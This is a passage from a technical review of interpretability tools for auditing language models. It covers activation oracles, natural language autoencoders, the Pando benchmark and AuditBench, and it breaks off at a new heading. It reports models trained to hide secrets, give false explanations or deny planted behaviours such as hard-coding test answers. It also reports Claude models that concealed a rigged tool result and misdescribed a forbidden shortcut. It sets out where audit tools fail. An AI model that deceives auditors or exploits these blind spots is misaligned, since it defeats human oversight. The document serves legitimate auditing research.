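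| What the subject was doing | Oracle from the original model | Oracles from subjects with other secrets | Subject's own oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a hint | 94 | 71 | 35 |
| Responding to a demand for the word | 74 | 50 | 18 |
| Responding to a request to think of the word silently | 82 | 51 | 18 |
| Giving a fixed, neutral reply | 68 | 4 | 0 |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

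(The paper describes 94, 71 and 35 as averages over all the situations, but its detailed results show that they are the figures for hints.)

The subject's own oracle did worst in every situation where any oracle succeeded. On hints, it scored 59 percentage points lower than the original model's oracle. Oracles that had trained on other secrets scored 23 points lower than the original model's oracle, so that part of the loss comes from training on any such secret. The other 36 points are specific to the oracle's own secret word.

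An oracle could guess the word from a good hint without using the activations. The neutral replies rule this out. The researchers fixed them in advance, for example as "I understand", so the word could come only from the activations. The oracle from the original model still found the word 68% of the time. Nearly all the other oracles failed, even on words that had played no part in their training, so the damage in this situation was mostly general.

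No oracle found the word when the subject was given unrelated questions, such as sums. So even a good oracle can help only if the auditor first gets the subject to use its secret, which is difficult if nobody knows what the secret is about.

Bersia and Gaintseva don't establish why training causes the blind spot, but it is possibly because none of the training questions asked for the secret. A subject that hides "leaf" may carry a trace of that word in its activations whatever the text is about, and an oracle can answer the training questions better if it learns to ignore the trace. Adding questions about the secret to the training would test this explanation, but an auditor would already have to know the secret to write them.

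### Evidence that the word reached the oracle

The subject's own oracle might have failed because the word never reached it, or because it received the word but didn't turn it into an answer. Bersia and Gaintseva argue for the second explanation, partly based on probes. On hints, a probe near the end of this oracle identified which of the five words the subject was hiding about 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A probe in the oracle from the original model was right only slightly more often.

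This evidence is weaker than it looks because the probe's training and test examples came from the same ten subjects, so the probe could have learned to recognise each subject by some other trace of that subject's training. Bersia and Gaintseva give a similar warning about their probes on the subjects themselves.

The *logit lens* is a more direct way to look for the word. It applies a model's final step to activations from an earlier layer to show which words they make most likely. In the last layer examined, with hints about "leaf", the word typically ranked about 3rd in the original model's oracle. It ranked 8,788th out of roughly 152,000 tokens in the leaf oracle and 68th in the moon oracle. The gap between the models' own oracles and the original one was small in the early layers and grew sharply towards the end.

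In the most convincing test, Bersia and Gaintseva removed the adapter's changes from six layers at a time. Removing them from the six layers just after the midpoint raised the probability of the secret word for all five words, by a factor of 1.5 to 3. For "flag" it rose from 0.25 to about 0.73, close to the 0.76 that the oracle from the original model gave. For "leaf" it rose only from 0.14 to 0.29, compared with 0.63 for the original model's oracle. The test used just 20 hints per word, but removing the changes could hardly have restored the word if the information had not reached those layers.

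Another experiment used a subject that was hiding both "leaf" and "moon". On hints, the leaf oracle gave "leaf" a probability of 0.011, compared with 0.060 from the original model's oracle and 0.069 from the moon oracle. The moon oracle gave "moon" a probability of 0.143, compared with 0.320 from the original model's oracle and 0.239 from the leaf oracle. All three oracles received the same activations, so the blind spot comes from the oracle's training.

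The effect was much weaker in strict subjects. On hints, the oracle from the original model named the word 44% of the time, compared with 39% for oracles from other subjects and 37% for the subject's own. When the subject refused to reveal the word, every oracle scored zero. Even the best oracle found little in strict subjects, so training had less accuracy to reduce.

Including ordinary conversation in the subject's training also reduced the effect. When it made up half of the training data of cooperative subjects, the figures were 78%, 73% and 66% on hints, but still 84%, 33% and 15% on neutral replies. The blind spot may be smaller in commercial models, whose training is far more varied than either mixture. It may also differ for other kinds of secret, since the experiment used one model and five common nouns.

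### Using an earlier version of the model

The results suggest that, as a precaution, an auditor can use an oracle made from a version of the model that predates the suspected flaw. The cooperative subjects in the table stated their word in only about 1% of their hints, so searching their replies for it would almost always miss the secret. Of the secrets missed this way, the subject's own oracle would also miss about 65%, and the oracle from the original model about 6%. On neutral replies, the figures were nearly 100% and 32%.

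Karvonen and colleagues already take this precaution, since they never train their oracles on a model that has learned a secret. An outside auditor would need the company to keep earlier versions and provide access to one. Someone must also know which version is early enough. If a flaw arose in the first stage of training, every later version may have it, and the original model's oracle is then in the same position as the subject's own oracle in the experiment.

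An oracle from an unrelated model may be unable to interpret the activations, even if it seems safer. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to describe Llama's activations, it got 0% to 20% of the answers right on the six tasks, while Llama got 41% to 84% right on its own activations. The earlier version of the subject is a compromise because it is similar enough to interpret the subject's activations but has not learned the same secret.

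### Whether the oracle's confidence is a warning

An auditor could tolerate many wrong answers if the oracle's confidence showed which ones were wrong. Torrielli and colleagues tested whether it does, using four oracles, 20 secret words and 6,000 samples per oracle. They asked each oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, then compared that rating with two other measures. The first was how many of 20 sampled answers agreed. The second, *forced choice*, was the probability the oracle gave each of the 20 words when shown the full list.

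The last three columns of the table give the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless measure scores 50%.

| Subject | Right, free answer | Right, forced choice | Stated number | Agreement | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 52% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 40% | 85% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 50% | 72% | 92% |
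| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 53% | 89% | 96% |

An oracle's stated confidence does not indicate whether its answer is right. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B stated higher confidence, on average, when it was wrong. Agreement between samples is a much better indicator, and forced choice is better still.

The oracle also finds more of the secrets with forced choice. In free text, it often writes a generic word such as "secret" or "password", which takes probability away from the real answer. Restricting the choice to the 20 candidate words rules out these generic answers. But an auditor looking for an unknown objective can't list the candidates. Torrielli and colleagues consider this the hardest case and suggest ranking the free-text answers by agreement or probability, then checking the top ones by hand.

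Such a ranking could still miss a shared blind spot, because an oracle can be confident despite having one. In an example from Bersia and Gaintseva, the leaf oracle gave its first choice an average probability of 0.86 on hints from the leaf subject, slightly more than the original oracle's 0.80. But it gave "leaf" only 0.28, compared with the original's 0.63. Repeated samples from the leaf oracle would often give the same wrong word. Across all five words, the subjects' own oracles were less certain than the original on hints but more certain on neutral replies, so uncertainty is not a dependable warning.

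### Descriptions that a second model can turn back into activations

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, which limits what it can learn to report. *Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) don't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the subject. The *verbaliser* receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of it. The *reconstructor*, which keeps only the earlier layers, receives the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both learn to reduce the average error

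$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\big\|^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. Anthropic, which developed the method, considers a description good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

Both copies of the model produce nonsense at first, so they first train on another model's summaries of the text. At this stage the descriptions capture 30–40% of the variation in the activations. Further training raises that to 60–80%. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting point helps keep the descriptions in readable English.

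Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release assessments of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA descriptions suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Those examples strongly confirm the descriptions because they don't depend on the model's activations.

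In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and a separate analysis of its features supported this. When Mythos Preview used a forbidden programming shortcut and labelled its code as not using it, the descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but the model's written output did not.

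Editing a description can also change what the model does. In one test, Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number and told that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the description had probably captured something that influenced the choice.

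The NLA training objective could produce a blind spot like the one in the oracles. If every activation contains the same component $c$, the reconstructor can learn to add $c$ regardless of the description, and mentioning it then doesn't reduce the reconstruction error. Describing a secret that is active only in some texts would reduce the error, because the secret varies between activations. NLAs have helped auditing agents find the cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour, so they can reveal at least some of what an auditor wants to find.

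### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false statements about the text the subject has just processed. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the text states that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives the real name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but the last two surnames end much like "Grizzell".

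Lek and colleagues had a language model split descriptions into separate claims and check each against the text. The table shows the percentage of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support. Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs with the published method and developed an alternative, Flow-NLA.

| Subject | Anthropic's released NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93 | 84 | 72 |
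| Gemma-3-12B | 83 | 78 | 61 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76 | – | – |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81 | 73 |

These figures may overstate the problem for an auditor. A true statement about what the subject was about to write could count as unsupported, because the text doesn't contain it yet. The descriptions are also informative despite their errors. Another model, given only the released NLAs' descriptions, picked the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

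More training made the descriptions more informative but less truthful. As reconstruction improved in the three retrained NLAs, an index of invented claims and writing faults rose, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a high but roughly constant rate of false claims in the NLAs for Claude. In both cases the training rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor, and a wrong name that resembles the right one may help it more than no name.

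Some true information also has no effect on the reward. Suppose an activation always has length 1 and is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. If $\mu$ is the average of the activations that fit a description, the lowest possible error is $2 - 2\|\mu\|$. Without a description, the four directions cancel, so $\mu$ is zero and the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out two directions, but left and right also cancel, so the error is still 2 and the verbaliser gets no credit. Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up with the description's help. If the noisy copy could fit either "up" or "right", the description "horizontal" reduces the error.

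Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA's claims about a text's theme were right more often than its claims about specific details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend that auditors look for themes and confirm them by other methods. Checking for repetition helps filter out random inventions, but it can't reveal something the verbaliser always leaves out.

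### What a description adds to the transcript

Auditors can check claims about the text, such as "the user asks about trademarks," by reading it. They need the tool for claims about the model's computation, such as "the model gave this answer because of a hint in the prompt," where errors are harder to notice. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, calls the first kind *transcript-level* truths and the second *processing-level* truths.

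A good reconstruction score can't establish either kind. If the verbaliser swapped the words "true" and "false" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back, the score would be unchanged, but a person reading the descriptions would draw the wrong conclusions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a private code, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse.

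Denamganaï tested whether a language model could identify facts about a transcript, using about 95 real conversations for each of two models. It had to pick the true account of a conversation from fluent alternatives with one or two altered claims. On a scale where 0 means no better than with mismatched evidence and 100 means perfect, it scored 92 to 100 when it read the transcript. With NLA descriptions instead, it scored 12 for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 for Gemma-3-12B. With an activation oracle's answers, it scored 19, but the oracle got one general request, whereas an auditor would normally ask about the disputed claims.

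The processing-level test was to determine whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Denamganaï established the truth by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations of both models, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. Judges who read those descriptions, or the oracle's answers, recovered little of the information about the hint's influence. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples of this exact question. An auditor can produce such examples only for an influence that somebody already suspects.

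## Pando: measuring what a tool adds when the model explains itself badly

An auditor who wants to know why a model made a decision can ask it, so a tool that reads the model's internals is useful only if it reveals something the model's answer leaves out. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues released the benchmark *Pando* in April 2026 to measure how much such tools add. It consists of 720 language models that follow known decision rules. Some explain their rule truthfully, some don't explain it, and some give a false explanation.

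### Models with known rules

Each model answers one type of yes-or-no question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Every case has ten named fields. Five have two possible values, such as Toyota or BMW, and five are numbers, such as the price. The rule for answering is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A one-field rule might be "yes if the car is used". A three-field tree checks three fields in turn and ends at one of eight branches, each marked yes or no.

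Zhong and colleagues drew the rules at random and trained a separate copy of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, on 100,000 examples of each rule. They kept only the copies that followed their rule more than 95% of the time. The rule never appears in the prompt, so a tool can't find it by recovering the prompt's text.

A third of the models learned only to answer yes or no. Another third also learned to give the true reason, for example "yes, because oversight = Low and risk > 70". The rest learned to give a false reason, taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one. For example, a model that checks whether logging is off might say it answered yes because tool access was enabled.

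Pando tests a tool by giving an agent ten cases with the audited model's answers, plus the tool's output on those cases. The agent consists of two language models. GPT-5.1 writes down the rule the audited model seems to follow, and GPT-4.1 applies it to 90 new cases. The agent's score is the percentage of the audited model's answers that it predicts correctly.

One version of the agent gets only the ten cases and answers. Another also gets the model's explanation, which the researchers obtain by starting the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting the model finish the sentence.

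### The elicitation confounder

If an auditor uses a tool to work out a model's hidden rule, but the model would have stated the rule when asked, the discovery doesn't show that the tool helped. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the *elicitation confounder*. It affects any benchmark that doesn't control what an auditor could learn by asking.

They also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten cases with their answers, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's answer to it. If the best possible agent has an accuracy of $A_0$ without the tool's output and $A_1$ with it, then

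$$0 \le A_1 - A_0 \le \sqrt{I/2}, \qquad I = I(Y;W \mid D,V,X).$$

$I$ is how much information the tool's output adds about the answer for someone who already has everything else. It is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss gives 0.69 nats. A tool that adds no information can't raise the best possible accuracy, and one that adds 0.02 nats can raise it by at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10 percentage points.

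The proof starts from an agent that gives "yes" a probability of $p$. Its best guess is right with probability $\frac12 + |p - \frac12|$. If the tool changes $p$ to $p'$, the average gain in accuracy can't exceed the average size of the change, $|p' - p|$. Pinsker's inequality then bounds that average change using the amount of information the tool provides.

For example, if $p$ is 50% and the tool moves it to 60% or 40%, equally often, accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The tool has supplied 0.0201 nats, which limits the gain to 10.03 points, so the bound is almost exact here. But if $p$ is 90% and the tool moves it to 95% or 85%, equally often, accuracy doesn't change because the agent guesses "yes" in both cases. The tool has still supplied 0.0145 nats, for which the bound is 8.5 points.

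The limit applies only to the best possible agent. A real agent that uses the ten answers poorly may gain more from a tool than the limit, because the tool can reveal something the agent could have worked out from those answers.

### Relevance patching, the logit lens and circuit tracing

The most direct way to find out which parts of a network matter is *activation patching*. A researcher runs the model on an input $x$, replaces the activation of one component $n$ with its value on another input $x'$, and records how an output score $L$ changes. This requires a separate run for every component. *Attribution patching* uses the gradient to estimate all the effects together:

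$$\text{estimated effect of } n = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}.$$

The estimate is poor when the slope at $x$ poorly predicts the change over the whole step to $x'$. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced *relevance patching*, which replaces the gradient with a steadier coefficient by treating some parts of the network as constants. For example, the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, multiplies its input $z$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $z$. Ordinary gradients account for how this factor changes, while relevance patching holds it fixed. The resulting coefficient is the GELU's output divided by $z$, which is its average slope between 0 and $z$.

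At $z = -0.75$, the GELU is near the bottom of a shallow dip, so its slope is almost zero. Raising $z$ to 2 raises the output by 2.12. The gradient predicts almost no change, while the fixed factor of 0.23 predicts a rise of 0.62. The second estimate is still much too small, but it shows that the input matters.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates from attribution patching and relevance patching with the results of real activation patching, on the task of identifying which of two people receives something. In the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, while relevance patching had 0.956. The improvement was smaller for attention layers.

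*Pando* uses relevance patching without a second input $x'$. It takes the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", computes the modified gradient for each token, and adds up the gradient sizes within each field. The result is essentially a saliency map with ten entries.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to earlier activations, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). In GPT-2, the middle layers often contain a sensible guess at the next word. According to nostalgebraist, the lens shows the model's guess after each layer, rather than how the layer updates it. It works less well on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

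*Circuit tracing* tries to show the model's computation as a graph that runs from the input tokens through labelled features to the output. Each link has a weight for how strongly one feature promotes or suppresses the next. The features come from *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what a layer does to its input. The graphs in *Pando* were so large that Zhong and colleagues kept only features related to the fields and cut the result to about 200,000 tokens.

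### What each source of information was worth

The table gives the percentage of new answers that the agent predicted correctly, with a 90% margin of error of about two points on each figure. The method in the last row uses no language model. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten answers, and predicts each new answer by a vote among them.

| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation | Truthful | Misleading |
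|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None (vote among decision trees) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model to explain itself works best when its explanations are truthful, but is worse than having no explanation when they are misleading. An ideal agent would never lose accuracy from extra information, and could even use a false explanation to rule out the fields it mentions, since the real rule never uses them. GPT-5.1 instead tended to follow the explanations. Of the wrong fields it named, 21.8% came from the false explanation, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

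An auditor usually doesn't know whether a model explains itself truthfully. Relevance patching scores 2.4 points lower than asking the model when its explanations are truthful and 5.6 points higher when they are misleading. On these figures, asking is the better choice only if more than about 70% of models explain themselves truthfully.

The vote among decision trees, which has no access to the model's internals, comes within 0.2 points of relevance patching on misleading models. Without explanations, the gap is 2.6 points. Some of the 4.7-point gain over the agent with no tool may therefore come from helping GPT-5.1 use the ten answers better. The comparison is somewhat unfair to relevance patching, because the vote assumes that the rule is a small decision tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

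There is stronger evidence that relevance patching adds information about which fields the rule uses. Zhong and colleagues measured this with F1, which falls when an agent names wrong fields or misses right ones. When the model gave no explanation, the agent scored 78.4 with relevance patching and 61.6 with no tool, while the vote scored 68.0. The advantage over no tool grew from 6 points for one-field rules to 23 points for four-field rules. The advantage in accuracy didn't grow in the same way, because a four-field tree has 15 branching points, and knowing the fields doesn't reveal the threshold at each one. With only three answers instead of ten, relevance patching raised accuracy by about 10 points on models that gave no explanation or a misleading one.

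None of the agents in the table got both the model's explanation and a tool's output, so the results for truthful models don't show how much a tool adds to a good explanation, which is what the bound limits. A later experiment combined the two, though not on truthful models. Zhong and colleagues let Claude Code, an AI coding agent, spend about 25 hours improving the auditing agent. The best of its 78 versions used relevance patching, the model's explanation and a search for simple rules that fit the answers. On car models without explanations, that version scored 82.7%, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching alone, a difference well within the margin of error. Claude Code also tried SAE features, attention weights and probes, and discarded them all.

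### Which field is present and which field matters

To find out why most tools didn't help, Zhong and colleagues turned the tools' outputs into a score for each field and analysed why the scores varied. They used 80 car models without explanations and the five fields that have two values. The table shows the percentage of the variation that each factor explains, with the additional share in the second and third columns.

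| Readout | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether the rule uses the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4 | 1.9 | 55.5 |
| Plain gradient | 5.3 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| Logit lens | 46.8 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| SAE, features distinctive of the text | 32.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| SAE, features ranked by gradient | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The labels of the distinctive SAE features mentioned the car's condition almost as often when the rule ignored it (110 times on average) as when the rule used it (123 times). They never mentioned colour, even in models that decided by colour. By contrast, the relevance score for condition rose from 2.5 when the rule ignored it to 9.0 when the rule used it.

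A model has to represent a car's condition to process a sentence about it, whether or not the condition affects the decision. The logit lens and the SAE labels mostly reflect the sentence's topic, which anyone can see by reading it. They are nearly insensitive to the model's rule, since their output hardly changes when one rule replaces another. A tool with this fault could still pass the comparison with a random network, because all of these models are trained and differ mainly in their rules.

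The SAE features ranked by gradient failed differently, because their labels almost never mentioned a car's fields. Even if the features contained the information, the agent had little chance of connecting them to the rule.

This analysis left out circuit tracing, so it can't explain why that tool failed. Circuit tracing is meant to follow the model's computation, and its poor result may have more to do with the shortened graphs or the transcoders. Zhong and colleagues used transcoders and SAEs made for the original Gemma and didn't retrain them on the models with planted rules.

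### Why a fragile method can still add information

Gradients belong to the family of methods whose maps moved from a truck to a cloud under a tiny perturbation. Despite this fragility, they can still be used to answer the question in *Pando*. If a model has learned to ignore a field, changing that field should have little effect on the yes-or-no score, so the score's gradient with respect to that field should usually be small.

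The agent also needs much less detail than someone comparing individual pixels, because it only has to rank ten fields and can average the scores over ten cases. In one example, the rule accepted only cars with low fuel economy. For a rejected car that did 55 miles per gallon, fuel economy had a relevance score of 29.6 and the next field had 11.1. But for an accepted car that did 25, price came first with 9.0, and fuel economy wasn't among the top four. Averaged over the ten cases, fuel economy scored 20.7 and the next field 9.8. The average identified the right field, although the accepted car's scores alone would have misled its owner.

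Relevance patching also removes some of the instability. The rippling function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ has a slope between −9 and 11, but near $x = 1$ its output divided by $x$ stays between 0.99 and 1.01. Relevance patching doesn't help with $\max(x_1, x_2)$, because a ReLU's output divided by its input is 1 or 0, the same as its slope, so the map still flips. So relevance patching should be steadier than the plain gradient where the network ripples, but not where it switches abruptly.

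A tool that comes entirely from the model can thus be useful if its errors differ from those in the model's explanation. They differed in *Pando*, where the wrong fields named by the agent with relevance patching came from the false explanation no more often than chance would predict. The false explanations affected what the models wrote but apparently had little effect on the gradients of their decisions.

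### How far the results carry

In the post *Pando: A Controlled Benchmark for Interpretability Methods*, one of the project's researchers trusts the negative results more than the positive ones. The fields correspond closely to particular tokens, which makes it easy to turn gradients into a score for each field. A real model may base its decision on something that no single word expresses, such as whether a user seems to be in distress. The other tools failed even on these simple rules, which is a bad sign for harder cases, though retrained SAEs or transcoders might do better.

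The gain also depends on how the models were trained. In the main experiment, the test cases used a phrasing that the models had not seen in training. When Zhong and colleagues trained and tested car models on the same phrasing, relevance patching gained only 2.2 points without explanations and 1.1 with misleading ones. Each figure comes from 80 models, which is too few to establish such a small gain.

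The training method can greatly affect how well a tool works. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They made sure the models showed each behaviour about equally often, then trained further models on the outputs of the first group. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the first group and 16.3% in the second. The logit lens's results also varied widely with the training method. The study didn't test input gradients, but its findings are a reason to repeat *Pando* with other training methods before relying on its ranking of tools.

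*Pando* doesn't test gradients against deliberate attempts to defeat them. Its misleading models learned to give false verbal explanations, but their training didn't reward misleading gradients. It also drew its test cases at random, so no perturbation targeted the tool. Auditing would be harder if a company chose the cases itself or trained its model to produce reassuring gradients.

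## Finding hidden behaviours, planted and natural

The rules in *Pando* use ten named fields, so an auditor knows where to look. With a commercial language model, the auditor usually doesn't know what the flaw is or which conversations would reveal it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor in this position needs access to the model's internals.

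### The case for internal access

Casper and colleagues use "white-box access" to mean full access, including the right to train the model further. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the company built the model, such as its training data and internal test results.

Nobody can query a model on every input, and a company that knows the tests can correct the model's outputs on those cases and leave the flaw in place. With access to the internals, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, retrain it briefly to see whether harmful abilities resurface, and apply interpretability tools.

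Their example of what interpretability adds is a chatbot that may pander to its users' political views. Querying the chatbot can only produce examples of it pandering or not pandering. If no classifier could tell from its activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the auditor would have stronger evidence that it doesn't pander. This reasoning is sound, because an output can't depend on information that the activations don't carry. But an auditor can't try every classifier, and a capable model will nearly always represent what a user has just said about politics. The classifier will then succeed, but the auditor still won't know whether the user's politics affect the answer. Most of the tools in *Pando* failed for the same reason, since they showed which fields were present but not which ones mattered.

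*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box results are certain to match how the system behaves in practice, a certainty no interpretability tool can provide, and black-box access carries less risk than deeper access, such as the risk of the weights leaking. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work at the company's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because the defence of black-box access leaves open when an auditor needs more. For the small clinical models that Liu and Yang tested, for example, an auditor needed only black-box access and a calculator.

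Three studies from 2026 test how much interpretability tools add to audits of language models. None tests attacks or retraining, which may be better reasons to demand access.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted each of 14 behaviours in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B and trained all 56 models not to confess. The behaviours include giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.

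The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It chatted with a target model, used one extra tool if it had one, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if another model judged any of the ten guesses correct. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 configurations, chat alone and chat with each of 12 tools, and ran each one 16 times on every target model.

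Three of the black-box techniques change how the investigator gets text from the target. *Text completion* drops the chat format and has the target continue raw text. *User sampling* has the target write the user's next message. *Prefilling* fixes the first words of the target's reply. In one version of each technique, the investigator wrote its own prompts. In the other, a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

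| What the investigator had besides chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, prompts written in bulk | 58.0% |
| User sampling, prompts written in bulk | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, prompts written in bulk | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, prompts written by the investigator | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

These techniques made no difference when the investigator had to write the prompts, but raised success by 16 to 23 points when another model wrote them. They also require more access than a customer normally gets. Sheshadri and colleagues designed the chat-only setting to resemble most commercial interfaces, so an outside auditor might need the company's permission to use the best "black-box" tools.

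The five white-box tools were activation oracles, SAEs, the logit lens and two kinds of steering, which changes activations while the model runs. The next table shows how much they changed the success rate on average, in percentage points, compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Lighter training against confessing | Heavier training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | +6.7 (40.2% to 46.9%) | −3.5 |
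| From conversations | Less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

The one clear gain comes from 14 models, one for each behaviour. Honesty steering lowered that gain, scoring 11 points below chat alone on these models. The other four tools averaged about 51%. Activation oracles were among the strongest tools, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

Text completion with bulk prompts reached 86.6% on the same 14 models. The way the researchers planted the behaviours probably explains much of this, since a model trained on documents about its own behaviour may reproduce those documents when it has to continue a text. Models trained on conversations had no such documents to reproduce. On the ones of these models with the heavier training against confessing, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best tool improved on chat by only 2.1 points.

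*AuditBench* doesn't measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and the investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Liu and Yang's auditor would have looked nearly perfect on such a test, although it also reported problems in most of its runs on clean models.

### Why informative tools didn't help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. A language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each tool's output was strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

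Part of the gap arises because the investigator underused its tools or used them badly. It did not try text completion in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available. When it could set the opening words of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway.

Tools can also draw the investigator away from methods that work. One configuration supplied transcripts from Petri, a program that puts models through risky scenarios. When the investigator read the summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as in runs with chat alone, and in half of these runs it used the questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. It identified deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

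A judge who knows the answer also has an easier task than an investigator who has to think of it. For a model that hard-codes test answers, the SAE listed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue to anyone who knows the behaviour. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

In another case, the clue was enough for the investigator to find the planted behaviour, which was opposition to AI regulation. With chat alone, it noticed this in 1 of 16 runs. SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about specific policies, and it succeeded in 8. With activation oracles it succeeded in 14, but two of the black-box tools with bulk prompts reached 15. The oracle added a great deal here over plain chat but nothing over better questioning, so a tool's measured value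 depends on what the auditor would otherwise do.

Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as investigators improve. Barez and colleagues likewise think it would be hard for a model to hide deception from a capable enough agent with varied tools, but they call getting clear gains from such tools an open problem.

### Steering as an audit tool

Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it writes:

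$$h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad v = h_{\text{honest}} - h_{\text{deceptive}}.$$

For honesty steering, Sheshadri and colleagues ran the target on two versions of a conversation that differed only in the last reply, one honest and one deceptive. They used the difference in activations at the last token as the steering vector $v$, with $\alpha$ setting the steering strength. The investigator then saw the target's normal and steered replies side by side. They hoped that steering the model toward honesty would make it reveal what it had learned to hide.

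Steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on false leads. A steered reply comes from an altered model, just as a heavily smoothed saliency map describes an altered network. The reply can suggest what to investigate, but only tests on the unaltered model can confirm it.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) proposes a more limited use, which is to change the strength of one named concept inside the model, such as maleness, and measure how sensitive the output is to the change. This suits testing a specific claim, for example that a patient's sex does not affect a model's advice, because the auditor already knows which concept to test. The method still depends on a vector that represents only that concept. If the vector for maleness also carries information about occupation, the auditor will measure the effect of both.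 When a trait appears in the prompt, editing the prompt is simpler and leaves the model unaltered.

### Planted bias in clinical models

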